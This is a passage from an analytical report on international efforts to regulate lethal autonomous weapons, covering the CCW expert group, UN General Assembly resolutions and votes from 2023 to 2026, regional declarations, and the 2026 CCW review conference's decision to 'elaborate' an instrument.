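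Klare probably goes too far in concluding that most participants appeared to favour abandoning the CCW, preferably for the General Assembly. Most of the 144 states made no statement, and the two lists cover different questions, since a government can want a treaty and want to negotiate it in the CCW, as the Netherlands did. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). SIPRI (2025) also found that the debate gives a false impression of a simple choice for or against negotiating a treaty.

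States' positions on the forum for negotiations also do not line up with their positions on what to ban. In the expert group's 2024 sessions, New Zealand, Pakistan and others wanted to confine autonomous weapons to areas without civilians and to allow them to target only objects. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such categorical limits (Palayer and Bruun 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Klare put Germany on the list of states for treaty talks and the United Kingdom on the other list, yet both opposed these limits, which are among the most contentious rules a treaty could contain.

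In *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, the expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, argued for keeping the talks in Geneva. He admitted that "we can't work miracles" but reminded the conference that "the important actors" took part in the group. The group had also done years of technical work and had a more ambitious mandate than before, with a report due at the 2026 review conference. Starting again elsewhere might lose both the expertise and the governments that build the weapons.

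Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, answered that the CCW was "a dead end" because states such as Russia could block any meaningful measure. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already urged states to leave it for a forum that decides by vote, as supporters of earlier weapons treaties had done. The General Assembly also includes states outside the CCW and can discuss policing, human rights and the spread of weapons, subjects that mattered a great deal in Freetown and Port of Spain.

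The record since Vienna supports the complaint about vetoes. The expert group's 2024 sessions were constructive, but Palayer and Bruun attribute this largely to its not having to agree on a report that year. Russia was one of the few states that would not accept even a prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot reasonably anticipate or control. In November 2024 it objected to observers participating in the annual meeting of CCW parties, which then had to proceed informally, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024).

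The Geneva talks still made some progress. The expert group's final report in September 2026 affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges. This affirmation carries more weight because Russia and the United States could have blocked it and did not. But their ability to block the text also limits it to what they will accept.

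Supporters of the CCW also tend to overstate what having the military powers take part would achieve. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia or the United States could allow one to be adopted and then not join. Having helped to write the rules might make them more willing to do so.

### A treaty without the military powers

The harder objection, which applies in any forum, is that if the states that build and use autonomous weapons refuse to join a treaty, the states that do join may only be giving up weapons they were never going to have. Gberie, who had often heard this argument, replied that under international law "accountability can be determined, whether states are parties or not".

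This is too optimistic as a matter of law. A treaty generally does not bind a state that has not accepted it. Its rules can bind other states if the rules become customary law, but that requires widespread practice by states that regard themselves as legally bound, and a major power that objects from the beginning may not be bound by the custom either. States outside the treaty remain accountable under existing IHL, but that would be true even if there were no treaty.

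The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, relied on experience instead, telling the Vienna conference that treaties on mines and chemical weapons save lives even though some states never ratified them. The chemical weapons treaty is a weak example, since the United States, Russia and China all joined it. The landmine ban is a much better comparison because all three stayed out. It could still save lives because its many members stopped making, selling and laying mines.

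It is uncertain whether autonomous weapons would follow the same pattern. A landmine is easy to recognise, and anyone who finds one can condemn whoever laid it. The wreckage of a drone strike may not show whether a person or a program chose the target, so a government outside the treaty could break its rules with less fear of exposure. Autonomous weapons may also be more useful to armies than mines, and therefore harder to give up.

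Governments might also refuse to join because they fear being left defenceless. Aguirre told the conference that a treaty would not stop countries from developing defences against autonomous weapons. This is a good answer for systems that shoot down drones or missiles, which most two-tier proposals would regulate rather than ban, but it will not reassure a government that expects to need autonomous weapons against attacking soldiers.

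The West African states have the most to lose if the producers stay out of a treaty. They fear that the weapons will reach armed groups, and a treaty without the main exporters would leave the largest sources of supply open. It could still close smaller ones, and it would give members a common standard for refusing to buy, make or transfer the weapons. That would be worthwhile, though less than the delegates in Freetown hoped for.

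Bilgeri argued that the hesitancy of a few states should not stop the others from making binding law. Austria nevertheless kept working in both the General Assembly and the expert group in Geneva. In April 2026 Kmentt, by then Austria's ambassador in Geneva, said that a single forum was not enough. He said the General Assembly could "democratize" the discussion by including every UN member, while Austria hoped the text before the expert group would become the basis for negotiations.

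## 2023 to 2026: what followed at the United Nations

On 1 November 2023, eight weeks after the Port of Spain conference, the First Committee approved the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Sierra Leone, which had not yet hosted its conference, belonged to the cross-regional group that drafted the text. Austria introduced it with the backing of more than 40 states. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) reports 164 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 78/241 on 22 December.

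The Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns about these weapons. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on how to do so and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report the following year. The resolution was modest and did not call for a treaty, so governments could support it without making concessions, and the United States voted for it. Some supporters wanted more. Egypt's representative told the committee that an algorithm must not have full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

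### The 2026 deadline

Four weeks before that vote, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, had made a much bigger request, jointly asking governments to finish negotiating a binding treaty with specific prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. They called the targeting of people by machines a moral line that humanity must not cross. Guterres repeated the deadline in his 2024 report to the Assembly. He followed the two-tier approach, calling for a ban on weapons that work without human control and cannot be used in compliance with IHL.

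Neither of them could open negotiations, so the deadline could only put pressure on governments. It also became less ambitious as 2026 approached. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the two organisations appealed again in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". By November, Guterres was urging states to move towards negotiating a treaty that in 2023 he had wanted them to complete by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) even describes 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations.

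### New York sends the question back to Geneva

The 2024 resolution, 79/62, set up informal consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots welcomed them in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) as the first UN talks on autonomous weapons to include all states. Caribbean and West African governments outside the CCW could take part without asking for observer status. However, the participants had no mandate to negotiate or draft rules.

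The UN General Assembly mentioned negotiations more directly in Resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). It noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument and called on the CCW parties to complete the "set of elements for an instrument" on which the expert group was working, "with a view to future negotiations". It gave no date for these negotiations. The Assembly also encouraged further exchanges among states and asked for more countries to join the CCW.

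The Assembly had thus become a place to put pressure on the Geneva talks, but it had not yet replaced them, as many campaigners had hoped it would. Using it for pressure suited governments that wanted a treaty and also wanted the military powers to take part, and it kept the majority large.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
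|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | | 163 in favour | |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because different numbers of states take part in each vote. In 2024, for example, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their support in the full Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Support in the committee fell slightly from 2023 to 2024, but comparing the Assembly's 152 votes in 2023 with the committee's 161 in 2024 would suggest growth. The committee's figure rose again to 163 in October 2026, a few weeks before the CCW review conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

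The biggest change in these years was the position of the United States. In 2025 it voted against the resolution, together with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The committee also voted on eleven paragraphs separately. According to the United Nations record, the United States opposed the paragraph that noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, and it opposed putting the subject on the next year's agenda. It was also the only state to vote against a paragraph that recalled his report and expressed appreciation for the New York consultations. India, which had voted against the first resolution, moved the other way. In 2025 it supported the text as a whole and abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations.

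### How the regional signatories voted

In 2023 no Latin American or Caribbean state voted against the resolution or abstained. In the committee, two ECOWAS members, Mali and Niger, voted against it, along with Belarus, India and Russia. In the full Assembly, Mali voted against it again and Niger abstained. The Assembly vote came four months before the Freetown conference, so neither state was breaking a promise made there. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

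Assuming all 33 Latin American and Caribbean states endorsed the Belén Communiqué, 26 of its endorsers voted for the resolution in the committee's roll call of 6 November 2025. Argentina and Nicaragua abstained, and Bolivia, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Venezuela did not vote. Venezuela was a sponsor of the text, so its missing vote hardly suggests opposition. Of CARICOM's 14 independent members, 11 voted in favour and the other three did not vote. Of the 15 states that belonged to ECOWAS at the time of the Freetown conference, 14 voted in favour, including Mali and Niger. The fifteenth, Cabo Verde, did not vote but had co-sponsored the text.

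Argentina is the clearest case of a signatory moving away from its commitment. It took part in the Belén conference, but in 2025 it abstained on the whole text and voted against the paragraph about future negotiations. The most likely reason is that Javier Milei became president in December 2023, since Argentina's other votes shifted too. The regional communiqué did not bind his government, which sees foreign policy differently. In the same session, Argentina opposed a resolution on keeping human control over nuclear command systems, and it joined only Israel and the United States in voting against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

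Nicaragua is harder to judge. It did not attend the Belén conference, so whether it ever endorsed the communiqué depends on the disputed count of signatories. In 2025 it abstained on the whole text but voted for the paragraph on future negotiations, the part closest to the communiqué's demands. Paraguay voted for the whole text but abstained on that paragraph.

The Freetown conference probably does not explain why Mali and Niger changed their votes, because both had since left ECOWAS and were unlikely to feel bound by its communiqué. They were also not simply following Russia, which still voted against.

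These votes are weak evidence that the conferences changed anyone's mind. Among the states from the two regions that voted in 2025, 95% supported the resolution, but so did 91% of voting states from the rest of the world. The gap is wider on the paragraph about future negotiations, at 94% against 86%. The conferences may not have caused even that gap, since the governments that agreed to regional declarations may already have favoured a treaty. The Assembly first voted on the subject after Belén and Port of Spain, so there is no earlier vote for comparison. Voting yes also committed states to little, because the Assembly never asked them to begin negotiating, whereas the communiqués did.

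Sponsorship is a slightly better test, because a government must choose to put its name to a text. Austria, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone were among the main sponsors in 2025 and Trinidad and Tobago was a co-sponsor, so all four hosts were still working on the issue. Of the 31 sponsors, 14 came from Latin America, the Caribbean or West Africa. But only two of those were West African and only two were CARICOM members, a modest number for a community that had promised to promote a common position in every forum.

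The 2025 resolution also overlaps with the regional texts. The Assembly expressed concern about autonomous weapons spreading to "non-State actors", affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons, and supported helping developing countries take part in the discussions. Governments had stressed these points in Port of Spain and Freetown. Since hosts of the conferences sponsored the resolution, they probably helped keep these concerns in the text, although other states share them.

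### The expert group's text

In Geneva, meanwhile, the expert group had been working on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised after each round of talks. In September 2025 a cross-regional group of 42 states declared the draft a good enough basis for negotiations. Their statement mattered because they made it within the CCW and did not ask anybody to leave that forum. A year later, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations.

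On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on its final report. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 parties, and under the consensus rule their agreement means only that none of them objected. AFP called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

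States weakened the report's text to reach that agreement. The director of Stop Killer Robots, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to dilute it, and Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, describes the result as heavily watered down. The report still kept the affirmation of human control and judgement, but it did not settle whether negotiations would follow. That decision fell to the review conference in November.

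### The review conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Russia had also disrupted CCW meetings with procedural objections in 2022 and 2024. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the issue was the European Union's right to speak. Rauf, giving a personal view, partly blamed the EU, which he said many delegations find hypocritical because it speaks strongly about Ukraine but says little about Gaza. The delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they spent the week in informal meetings.

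States considered three main proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to launch negotiations and finish them within a year, a deadline that about a dozen states supported. Peru proposed two years, and a clear majority backed the plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding result. Only the American proposal would have ruled out a treaty from the start. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, which had also hosted regional conferences, did not join Austria in proposing immediate negotiations.

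Løvold gives the fullest account of how the delegates got from the majority's proposal to the final decision. By Thursday evening they had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the proposal's operative parts. Somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The new text also had a narrower purpose, which was mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law and to add new rules only "where necessary". This wording would have satisfied states that think IHL is already adequate, but it would have made the bans in the Caribbean declaration much harder to include.

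On Friday afternoon a compromise emerged, a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that would be, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. During the night the states that wanted a treaty went back to seeking a plain protocol. They then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", but soon gave up that presumption.

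Guterres had asked the delegates that week for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". At about two in the morning the draft text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with work to continue through 2027 and 2028.

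Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow that would have allowed agreement to negotiations of any kind. If that was true, the majority could not have saved the word "negotiate" by weakening the rest of the text, and it gained very little by giving up the commitment to a protocol. Løvold's account also does not show that Russia and the United States were equally responsible for the final text. He names both in his headline and says that both weakened the proposals, but the specific objections he reports from the last hours are Russian. The meetings were closed, so it is possible that the United States had no need to object once Russia had.

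### Half full or half empty

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. There is a reasonable case for the more optimistic view. In 2021 the parties had asked the expert group only for "possible measures", and the United States had resisted even the word "instrument". The group later worked on elements of an instrument, and its task now is to produce the instrument itself by a set date.

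The verb "elaborate" is also less of a defeat than it sounds. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee negotiated one. Its mandate specified a convention, however, while the CCW parties have agreed on an "instrument" that could turn out to be a protocol, a political declaration or a mixture of the two.

Campaigners therefore considered the outcome a failure. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", ABC News reports. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking, for the fourteenth year, while the weapons "enable atrocities". Løvold sees the veto that Russia and the United States keep at every stage as the decisive problem. Even if the expert group finishes a good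 text in 2028, the parties must still agree by consensus to adopt it as a binding protocol.

The campaigners have the better argument about a treaty, since nothing in the new mandate makes Russia or the United States more likely to accept one. Nakamitsu describes the talks themselves more fairly, since they could easily have ended with no mandate. Brazil had wanted to start negotiating at once, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that diplomats are "very slow" and that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

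### Talks outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Rauf expects a slower decision. He thinks these states are increasingly prepared to leave, but whether they start something like the Oslo process on cluster munitions depends on the next two years of work in Geneva and, if that work fails, on their political will. In the days after the conference, the calls to go elsewhere came from campaigners and commentators rather than from a government offering to host negotiations.

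The new mandate makes such an offer harder to justify before 2028. A government that wants to leave will have to explain to its more cautious partners, including states such as the Netherlands that prefer the CCW, why it will not wait for the expert group to finish. But supporters of a treaty no longer need to show that they tried to reach a compromise in Geneva, because they gave up most of their proposal in one night and still did not get negotiations.
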